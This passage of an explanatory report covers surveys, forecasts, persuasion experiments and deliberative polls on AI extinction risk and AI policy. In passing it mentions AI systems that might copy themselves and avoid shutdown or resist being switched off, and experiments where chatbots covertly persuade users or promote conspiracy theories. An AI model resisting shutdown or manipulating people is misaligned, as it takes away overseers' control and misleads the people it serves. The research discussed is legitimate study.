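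The two sides were much closer over a thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The skeptics took the risk seriously even at 0.12%. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

A much larger survey is the source of the often-repeated claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or journals, about 15% of those they contacted. Each respondent who answered about extinction saw one of three questions, all of which also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity:

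| How likely is it that ... | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances will cause this? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| future AI advances will cause this within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| human inability to control advanced AI will cause this? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because some respondents gave very large probabilities. The median in the third row is twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, which is inconsistent because losing control of AI is only one of those routes and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each question, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but the wording apparently affected the answers about as much as anything the researchers knew.

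Wording also had large effects elsewhere in the survey. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question asked about every occupation. In a related study of college graduates, the median chance of extinction from AI was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds and saw examples of other rare events, such as a lightning strike. The public's "probability of extinction" in an opinion poll may therefore depend mostly on the answer format.

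Grace and colleagues treat the framing effects as evidence that the forecasts are unreliable. They add that their respondents are experts in AI but have no known skill in forecasting. Many are unfamiliar with basic AI safety concepts.

Other researchers have criticized the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that the survey approached AI from the perspective of existential risk and had respondents assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. He declined to take part. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the survey had left out the main conferences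 on AI ethics. Critics also noted that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received money from funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that gives AI risk high priority.

Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to only part of the survey. One question asked people to suppose that such machines would exist, and the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%. The three questions in the table made no such assumption and got similar answers. Van Erven's criticism is harder to answer. Respondents who didn't have to describe a route to extinction may not have thought of one, or may have imagined quite different ones. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern at all. The survey does show that, but it is much weaker evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 0.5% or 20%.

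AI Impacts ran a fourth edition of its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* on the methods still listed the results as "coming soon".

### Why a track record says little about catastrophe

Suppose Ben finds the tournament's two estimates of extinction, 3% and 0.38%, equally credible, and humanity survives to 2100. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%. By Bayes' rule, Ben's confidence in the superforecasters' estimate should rise from 50% to

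$$\frac{0.9962}{0.9962 + 0.97} \approx 50.7\%$$

After decades of waiting, he would have learned almost nothing about who was right. By the same calculation, someone who had found those two forecasts equally credible should be about 79% confident in the experts' forecast after seeing the Olympiad result. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy is slow and good substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Accuracy on short-run questions is the obvious substitute, but in the tournament its correlations with people's estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. Similarly, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 about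 as accurately as people who expected it later.

The experts' better record on AI benchmarks doesn't make their 3% estimate of extinction risk better than the 0.38% estimate. Predicting a test score requires a sense of how quickly models improve, but predicting extinction also requires judging what goals AI systems will have, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how governments will react. Nobody has a tested record of predicting all of these together.

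The record justifies giving weight to expert judgment on questions that can be checked within a few years, particularly when a decision-maker combines many forecasts, compares them with the trend and allows for past forecasts of AI ability having been too low. Experts, superforecasters and the public have all yet to show comparable skill in forecasting a catastrophe without precedent. Specialists can still say what evidence would change their minds. In the 2023 debate, one of the most useful questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But by the participants' own estimates, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between them.

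## What brief information does to lay and expert judgments

An hour of discussion or a few pages of reading can change what laypeople think about AI risk. Specialists seem to change their views less, though few studies have tested them. Studies of these changes rarely check whether people end up closer to the truth.

### An hour at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a public book talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

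*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports matched answers from 89 audience members who completed the same optional, anonymous survey before and after the event. The main question, on the likelihood of extinction or permanent disempowerment, came from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, with the added assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

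Those two numbers make the change look bigger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. Of the rest, 29 moved up and six moved down. When people answer in wide ranges, the median can jump to a different range because a few people near the middle changed their answers.

How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard or read about the arguments:

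| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all.) The groups started with similar estimates, so the differences between them appeared during the event. But in the bottom row, two of the ten people moved down, which could easily be chance. "Expert level" is the respondents' own description of how well they knew the debate, so the label could include an avid reader with no technical training and leave out a machine learning researcher who answered honestly but had never followed the debate.

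The share of people who were very or completely confident in their answers also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among those who had heard only a little before. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. Since 35% of respondents still put the risk below 40% after the event, most of that group must have agreed too. Whether a risk deserves priority is a mixed question, and people can answer yes without thinking a catastrophe is likely.

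This audience was unusual in that 57% of respondents put the risk at 40% or higher before anyone spoke. By contrast, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters polled around the start of June thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. The Harvard study also had no control group, so it can't show how the same people would have answered after a different talk. Soares was assessing the effect of his own talk, in a study he wrote with the evening's moderator, and respondents could easily guess which answer he hoped for. Anonymity would have reduced the pressure to please him, but Kestin and Soares acknowledge that it can't eliminate that pressure.

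The survey asked about familiarity only at the end, so people surprised by the talk might have decided they had known less than they thought and reported less familiarity. This would make newcomers look easier to sway than they were.

### What a shift from 50% to 70% implies

Bayes' rule gives a way to judge whether a shift is reasonable. It is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. New evidence multiplies a person's odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For someone who goes from 50% to 70%, the ratio is

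$$\frac{0.7/0.3}{0.5/0.5} \approx 2.3$$

So this listener treats what she heard as about 2.3 times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't.

The same evidence would raise an AI researcher's estimate from 5% to about 11%, and a superforecaster's from 0.38% to about 0.9%. A talk can therefore add 20 points to one person's estimate and half a point to another's even if neither person is stubborn. Starting points matter when comparing a lay audience with forecasters, but they don't explain the pattern at Harvard, where the groups began close together.

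A shift of 2.3 after an hour's talk could be reasonable. Everyone who came could tell from the book's title what Soares believed, and he would presumably have given the talk whether or not he was right. But listeners could learn how good his arguments were and how well they stood up to Kestin's objections. People new to the arguments might reasonably find them stronger than expected, while those who had known them for years had already taken them into account and had little reason to change their views. The Harvard pattern is therefore roughly what good reasoning would produce, but we would also see it if newcomers were simply easier to persuade.

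One way to tell these apart is to ask whether listeners could have predicted the direction in which they would move. Suppose Ana's estimate is 50%, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that a talk will raise it to 70%. For her 50% to make sense now, she has to expect the remaining cases to bring her down to 20% on average, because

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.5$$

If she expects to go up or stay put but never down, she should raise her estimate before the talk starts.

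None of the 15 Harvard newcomers moved down. They may still have reasoned well, since they all heard the same talk, and it could have been better than anyone expected. It would be more worrying if newcomers moved toward the speaker's view whichever side the speaker took. Testing this would require at least a second evening, with an equally able speaker arguing that the danger is small.

### Headlines, briefing packets and slogans

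The Harvard event had no control group, but randomised experiments do. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest set, three online experiments run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short opening texts on one topic, either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

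The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is a modest change, but five headlines are also little information. The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so it is hard to tell whether people changed their views about what AI will do or what it could do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

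They mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation, as some critics say. They found no consistent sign of it. In the first experiment, the existential headlines slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms. In the second, the headlines seemed to lower ratings of how serious those harms would be, but the result narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests and didn't recur in the third. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones throughout. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, points out that this evidence concerns individuals. Talk of extinction could still affect what institutions fund or regulate.

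Longer texts can also change people's opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), Americans recruited online read excerpts from published articles and took a comprehension test. Hou and colleagues kept the 815 people who answered at least seven of its nine questions correctly. Most of them had read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described the software as if it were a person, and others didn't. This difference had little or no effect on nearly every opinion measured, although the wording of a survey question can change people's answers a great deal.

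Another 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. They didn't change their minds about whether AI would replace human workers or how much responsibility developers bear for harms. The results were inconclusive on whether they changed their minds about humans losing control of AI, even though this question was much closer to the subject of the articles.

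Hou and colleagues compared this group's answers before and after reading, but not with a control group's. They also asked different questions about safety testing each time, which may explain some of the lost confidence. The result on AI's overall effect is more reliable because that question stayed the same.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to demand stronger AI policy, and in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they tested campaign messages to find ones that would get people to act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Each person judged 15 sets. Messages about jobs and children did best overall, and messages about existential risk did worst.

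The test measured which messages people preferred and didn't record their beliefs before or after, so it doesn't show that warnings about extinction leave beliefs unchanged. A person can accept that AI might end humanity and still find a message about their daughter's job prospects more compelling. The voters in Jain's poll seem to be like this, since 27% thought extinction likely but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

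The message test suggests that whoever chooses the topics for a public consultation can influence its results. A company could brief one panel entirely on job losses and another entirely on engineered viruses without saying anything false, and the two panels might well recommend different priorities.

### Experts given a few pages to read

Researchers have tested experts this way much less often. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety and got answers from 111. About two-thirds were academic researchers, and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", on a five-point scale, then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

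Field assigned the four passages at random. In one, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author, explained why AI systems may not do what people want. Another was Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, and a third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The control was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither extinction nor artificial general intelligence. After reading, the experts were slightly more concerned about AI risk, but the change was too small and uncertain to count as an effect. They found Russell's passage the most convincing.

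The experts surveyed fell into two clusters. The first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. The second saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself, and knew more about AI safety research. Still, 77% of all respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

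Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of the debate. For example, 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running, and it is central to the argument that a system might resist being switched off.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the skepticism. Experts who knew the concept better were a little less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, a good explanation should make these experts less skeptical. The reading experiment could have tested this.

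Field's null result is compatible with experts being just as easy to move as laypeople, because the study was small. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. With groups of that size, the study could reliably detect a passage's effect only if it moved experts by something like 0.8 points more than the control did, assuming that people's answers before and after reading were fairly strongly correlated. If a passage had moved experts by 0.28 points, as headlines moved Hoes and Gilardi's lay participants in their first experiment, the study would probably have missed it at least three times in four.

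The passages also took less than five minutes to read, and some experts may have read them before. Field suggests that experts may be defensive about their views, but some gave reasons for rejecting what they read. One complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to extrapolating from a graph. Simple trend lines did well in the forecasting tournament, so that objection may be mistaken, but the person who made it had engaged with the argument.

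The tournament, in which months of argument changed few forecasters' minds, is better evidence that specialists are hard to persuade than Field's experiment is. The Harvard "experts" add little because there were only ten and their expertise was different. They said they knew the arguments about AI risk very well, whereas most of Field's respondents knew machine learning well and those arguments poorly. If familiarity with the arguments keeps people from changing their minds, Field's respondents should have behaved more like the Harvard newcomers.

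### Learning or persuasion

A person who changes their mind after a briefing may have learned something, or may have yielded to a skilled advocate. Kestin and Soares lean toward the first explanation because people whose estimates shifted also tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign of greater clarity.

Research on persuasion gives reason to doubt that sign. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it by text with a human or an AI model. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI models moved people about 13 points toward the side the models argued. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points.

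The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models were no more persuasive than coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

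The people being persuaded could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Both kinds were equally associated with feeling that they had learned a lot. Whether people thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). So feeling better informed after a briefing is poor evidence of being better informed. The finding concerns policy debates with strangers, and a public talk with a moderator who pushes back may go better. But Kestin and Soares didn't test what their audience had learned, so the rise in confidence doesn't show whether the audience was better informed.

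Most of the change in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also wore off. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. If the Harvard audience's average shift of about six points faded at the same rate, it would be under one point by now. People forget true things too, so fading doesn't prove that they had learned nothing. But a regulator who surveys people minutes after a briefing may record views that few of them will still hold when a decision takes effect.

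How often and how directly people encounter an argument also matters. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 US voters a chatbot to use in their daily lives. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

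The eight weeks of chats shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote for a payment of $1,500 a month, those shifts would be roughly 1 and 21 percentage points. One reason for the gap is that the subject never came up for 40% of the eight-week group. But even among people who did get the chatbot's arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, because passing remarks in chats about other things had less effect than the sustained argument in the single conversation.

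Survey briefings and public talks resemble a single conversation in that they hold people's attention on one subject long enough to change their answers. Ordinary life seldom does this, so the changed answers can't be used to forecast where public opinion is heading.

The open conversation also made supporters of a basic income less supportive and opponents more supportive. That could be learning, if each side had previously heard only its own arguments. But this means that a shift toward basic income among people who have just heard the case for it is no evidence that basic income is a good idea, because the case against it would have shifted them the other way.

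Questions with known answers are more revealing because they show whether people moved toward the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared AI models that argued for conspiracy theories with models that argued against them in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They conclude that people aren't inherently more resistant to misleading AI than to informative AI. Still, arguments against conspiracy theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections could undo the damage done by the misleading models. Telling a model to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. These results suggest that the writers of a briefing have to ensure its accuracy, because the audience can't be relied on to catch errors.

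### A study that could tell them apart

To find out whether a briefing on AI risk teaches people or merely persuades them, researchers would need to randomise who reads what. One group could read the case that the danger is large, another the case that it is small, a third both, and a control group something unrelated. Advocates of each side should write their own case and check the other's factual claims, so that both cases are well argued and free of false statistics.

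The group that reads both cases is the most informative. If the one-sided groups move in opposite directions and this group stays where it started, the one-sided shifts came from reading only half the argument. If this group moves up almost as far as the group that read only the warnings, the warnings remained persuasive even when people also read the rebuttal. That wouldn't prove the warnings right, since one side may have had the better writer, but it would be stronger evidence than the Harvard event could provide.

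Everyone should also take a knowledge test before and after reading, on facts that both sides accept, such as what instrumental convergence means or what a particular safety test measured. Researchers could then see whether the people who learned most were the ones who changed their estimates. A test like Hou and colleagues' shows that people understood what they read, but someone can understand and remember every fact in a one-sided packet and still end up further from the truth. Everyone should answer the same questions again several months later. If people still know the facts but have returned to their old estimates, the facts probably didn't cause the original change.

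The study also needs questions with known answers. The forecasting tournament supplies some, such as how much hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost in 2024, or how well AI would do on a test about long texts. Few laypeople know how these turned out, and researchers could exclude those who do. Participants would read a case for one side, based only on what people knew in 2022, then give a probability. Some of these cases would argue for the side that turned out to be right, and others for the wrong side.

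Let *R* be the average shift toward the briefing's conclusion when the conclusion is right, and *W* the average shift when it is wrong. Then

$$\text{learning} = R - W$$

If people move toward whatever they read, *R* and *W* will both be large and nearly equal. Suppose they start at 50% and move 12 points toward right conclusions and 11 points toward wrong ones. Their Brier score is (0.62 − 1)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.144, when the briefing is right and 0.61<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.372, when it is wrong. The average is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by staying at 50%, even though they moved a little further when the briefing was right.

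Running the study on experts as well as laypeople would be hard. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups takes about 400 people in each, so four groups would need about 1,600 (somewhat fewer if the analysis uses their earlier answers). At Field's rates of response and dropout, this would require inviting roughly 20,000 experts. The 2024 survey of AI researchers collected 4,260 usable answers, so a well-funded team could do it. The study should record each expert's field and how well they know the arguments, because a machine learning researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence may respond much more like a layperson than like a safety researcher.

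When a briefing changes someone's values, for example by making her care more about people who will live a century from now, researchers can only check whether she has her facts right and whether she still holds those values after hearing the opposing arguments.

Even on factual questions, people who learn well from a briefing about hydrogen prices may not learn well from one about extinction, so testing briefings on hydrogen prices is more useful for rejecting them than for approving them. If one style of briefing shifted people's estimates of hydrogen prices as far when it was wrong as when it was right, a regulator would have little reason to trust the 20 points it added to someone's estimate of extinction risk.

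## What longer deliberation adds

A mini-public usually lasts a weekend or longer and gives laypeople much more time and help than a talk or a few pages of reading. Mini-publics on AI have taught participants some basic facts and changed some of their opinions, mostly about how chatbots should treat users.

### How a mini-public works

The details vary, but most mini-publics follow five steps:

1. The organizers choose members by lot, or from a polling company's panel, so that the group matches the population on characteristics such as age, gender and education.
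2. Members receive a briefing that sets out proposals with arguments for and against each. Outside advisers check it for balance.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups, where a moderator stops a few people from doing all the talking, and each group agrees on questions for the experts.
4. Experts with opposing views answer the questions in front of everyone.
5. Members vote or fill in a final survey.

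The two main kinds of mini-public differ mostly in how they end. In a deliberative poll, members privately answer the same survey before and after deliberating, and they don't have to agree. The organizers usually survey a control group that doesn't deliberate. In a citizens' assembly, members write policy recommendations together. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* proposes a permanent citizens' assembly for the UK.

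A poll can measure how opinions changed, but its participants can only rate proposals that someone else wrote. Members of an assembly can recommend something the organizers never thought of, but a list of recommendations doesn't show how many the members already supported before deliberating.

### A weekend on chatbots

The best-documented case on AI is a deliberative poll that Meta ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US deliberated online, while a control group of 1,108 answered the same two surveys without deliberating (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Software moderated the video discussions by managing the speaking queue and prompting people who had said nothing.

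Participants rated 38 proposals about chatbots, nearly all of which raised value questions or mixed questions of value and fact. Whether a chatbot may say offensive things if users know to expect it is mostly a value question. Whether it should use someone's past conversations to improve its answers is a mixed question, because it depends on how much the answers improve and how much privacy matters.

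To find the effect of deliberating, Chang and colleagues subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change:

$$\text{effect} = (P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Subtracting the control group's change can make a big difference to the estimated effect. German participants' support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users fell by 0.69 points on a scale that ran up to 10. The control group's fell by 0.50 points, so the estimated effect of the weekend was only −0.19, too small to distinguish from chance.

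The most consistent effects were on personal data:

| "AI chatbots should use past conversations ..." | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even if the user is not informed | −1.15 | −0.46 | −0.49 | −0.60 |
| if the user is informed and can access and delete the history | +0.57 | +0.33 | +0.99 | +0.51 |

All of these except Germany's were statistically significant. People seem to have started with a general feeling about chatbots remembering things and ended with a more definite view of the conditions under which they would accept it.

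Most opinions didn't move this much. Across the four countries, 30 of 144 comparisons with the control group were significant, when chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation made Brazilians less keen on chatbots that present the views of international organizations even where these conflict with local views, but it made Spaniards keener. A briefing that pushed everyone in one direction wouldn't have done that, although the two groups deliberated separately and may have heard different arguments.

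Participants also learned some basic facts, though many still didn't know them afterward. The share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose from 34% to 50% in the US, from 40% to 60% in Germany, and from 25% to 33% in Brazil. Even after the weekend, only 37% of Americans could pick out an accurate definition of how chatbots work, and 24% knew what kind of data language models train on, although the briefing had contained all the answers.

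### Later polls and assemblies

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has since run several more polls on AI. Its 2025 *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* covers a poll in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another, on a Colorado law about algorithms that help make decisions on jobs, housing and health care. Participants discussed whether the developer of such a system or the company that uses it should be legally responsible for it. This is a mixed question, because the answer depends partly on which of them can prevent a mistake.

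In November 2025 six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in a poll in the US and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to these if the agent had to get the user's approval before finalizing anything. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences instead of guessing from their location or language. Both summaries describe the views participants reached, but not how much those views had changed.

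Governments have mostly preferred assemblies. Belgium convened a panel in 2024 while holding the presidency of the Council of the European Union. According to the Belgian EU Presidency's *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, its members produced nine key messages and concluded that the EU's AI Act still didn't fully match citizens' concerns. In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State asked residents how its government should use AI, if at all. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that they made 35 recommendations, on subjects including privacy, human oversight and environmental impact, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they had considered more than 50. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents 20 proposals from a four-day assembly that a Swiss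 technical university organized.

| Mini-public | Members | Main question | Kind | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Stanford, October 2024 | Nearly 900 | How proactive and personalized should AI agents be? | Mostly value | 1,033 |
| Stanford, October 2025 | 202 from across the US, 52 from Colorado | What duties should the makers and users of decision algorithms have? | Mixed | 273 and 67 |
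| Six companies and Stanford, November 2025 | 503 | What should AI agents do, and with what safeguards? | Mixed | None mentioned |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | What should the EU's AI policy be? | Mixed | None mentioned |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 | What problems does AI raise, and what should be done? | Mixed | None mentioned |
| Snohomish County, spring 2026 | 29 | How should the county government use AI? | Mixed | None mentioned |

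The Colorado comparison, with 52 participants and 67 controls, was too small to reliably detect an effect of less than about half a standard deviation, which is large for a change of opinion.

None of these mini-publics focused on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. They provide evidence of how deliberation affects people's preferences about chatbots, agents and public services, but little evidence of how well a lay panel would judge whether a model can help build a weapon.

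### Letting an AI mediate

Deliberation is slow and hard to scale. A US consultation on who should receive donated kidneys produced new rules that doctors and patient groups praised, but it took 20 years. James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, describes a trilemma among counting everyone equally, including as many people as possible, and having them think carefully. An election achieves the first two, while a deliberative poll achieves the first and third.

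In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried to ease this trade-off with the Habermas Machine, a system of language models named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts a set of statements, for example 32, that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. Members then rank some of the top statements themselves and criticize the winner, and the system revises it. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

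Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterward. The machine at first weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but gave minority views extra weight after processing the critiques.

Whoever designs the system has to decide how much weight a minority should get, which is itself a value question. Suppose three people rate a statement in favor of a looser biology filter 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and a compromise 6, 6 and 6. A rule that maximizes the average rating picks the looser filter, while one that protects the least satisfied person picks the compromise. Tessler and colleagues note that both kinds of rule were tried in an earlier version of the system.

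*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views through discussion. The 2024 procedure also gave participants no new facts, so it could help them agree on wording but not correct a mistake they shared.

More recent projects try to save participants' time as well as the mediator's. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people using an AI mediator still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a similar idea with 746 people. Most preferred to take part themselves, although they liked having an agent better than giving their views to a single AI model. The agents moved policies toward what the people they represented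 wanted, but agents instructed to be wordier or less cooperative had more influence. People who know how to instruct an agent could therefore gain power over those who don't, which would undermine the equality that choosing members by lot is meant to provide.

Replacing people with a model that guesses their views would be worse. Smith (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that surveys of AI "digital twins" estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

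### Who sets the agenda and who turns up

The organizers of a mini-public choose the topic, the briefing and the experts. In 2023 Meta picked the four countries, and participants discussed how humanlike a chatbot should be, not whether Meta should slow down its AI development. The Belgian Foreign Ministry organized the 2024 panel and chose its theme. Organizers reply that outsiders check their materials. In the six-company poll, academics and nonprofits vetted the briefing, and some also answered participants' questions. That helps with bias in the briefing, but advisers who check whether 38 proposals are fairly described may not ask why others were left out. And because participants all read the same briefing, agreement among 1,500 of them is weaker evidence than agreement among 1,500 people who reached their views independently.

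People who accept an invitation also differ from those who decline. For the 2023 poll, YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people from its opt-in panels. A third were interested in taking part, but fewer than one in ten of those interviewed did. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, less than a year after its release. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education, and think they generalize to each country's population. But people who give up a weekend to discuss chatbots are probably more interested in them than others of the same age, gender and education, and this weighting can't correct for that.

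The control group only partly solves this problem. It came from the same pool of interested people, but 74% of its members completed the study, compared with 39% of those invited to deliberate, so the two groups were no longer equivalent. In Germany, they already differed significantly on several proposals before the weekend. Five of Germany's eight significant effects were on those proposals, and in all five the participants moved toward the control group. Deliberation could have caused this, but we would also expect it if the participants' first answers had been unusually high or low by chance and then returned to normal. The finding about using people's conversations without telling them is more solid, because in the US the groups started out level and in Brazil the gap widened.

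Deliberation can also polarize people, because those who already agree can talk each other into a more extreme version of their view. Mini-publics try to prevent this by mixing people and presenting both sides, which seems to work fairly well. In the 2023 poll, chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together. In Spain, the gap between men and women on allowing romantic relationships with chatbots shrank from about 19 percentage points to 12. There were exceptions. In Brazil, men became keener on humanlike chatbots and women less keen, which widened the gap between them from 7 points to 14.

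If deliberation does change people, they no longer represent the public, which hasn't deliberated. Before the weekend, 46% of Spanish participants favored making chatbots as humanlike as possible if users are informed, and afterwards 62% did. The first number is a better guide to how people will respond to a product next month, so a company that relied on the second might be surprised by how its Spanish customers reacted. Defenders of deliberative polls reply that the second number shows what the public would think under better conditions. It is a better guide to what people would accept if they had considered the trade-offs. A company that publishes only one of the numbers should say which it is.

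Finally, decision-makers can ignore the results. The Belgian panel met in 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the text of the AI Act in December 2023, so it could hardly influence the Act. One member hoped that the panel's input would "lead to concrete actions", according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*. Snohomish County's council has promised only to consider turning the recommendations into law. Elected councilors have good reason not to bind themselves to whatever 29 residents decide. But they could commit to answering each recommendation in public by a fixed date, which would make it harder to quietly drop the inconvenient ones.

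### Disputes among specialists

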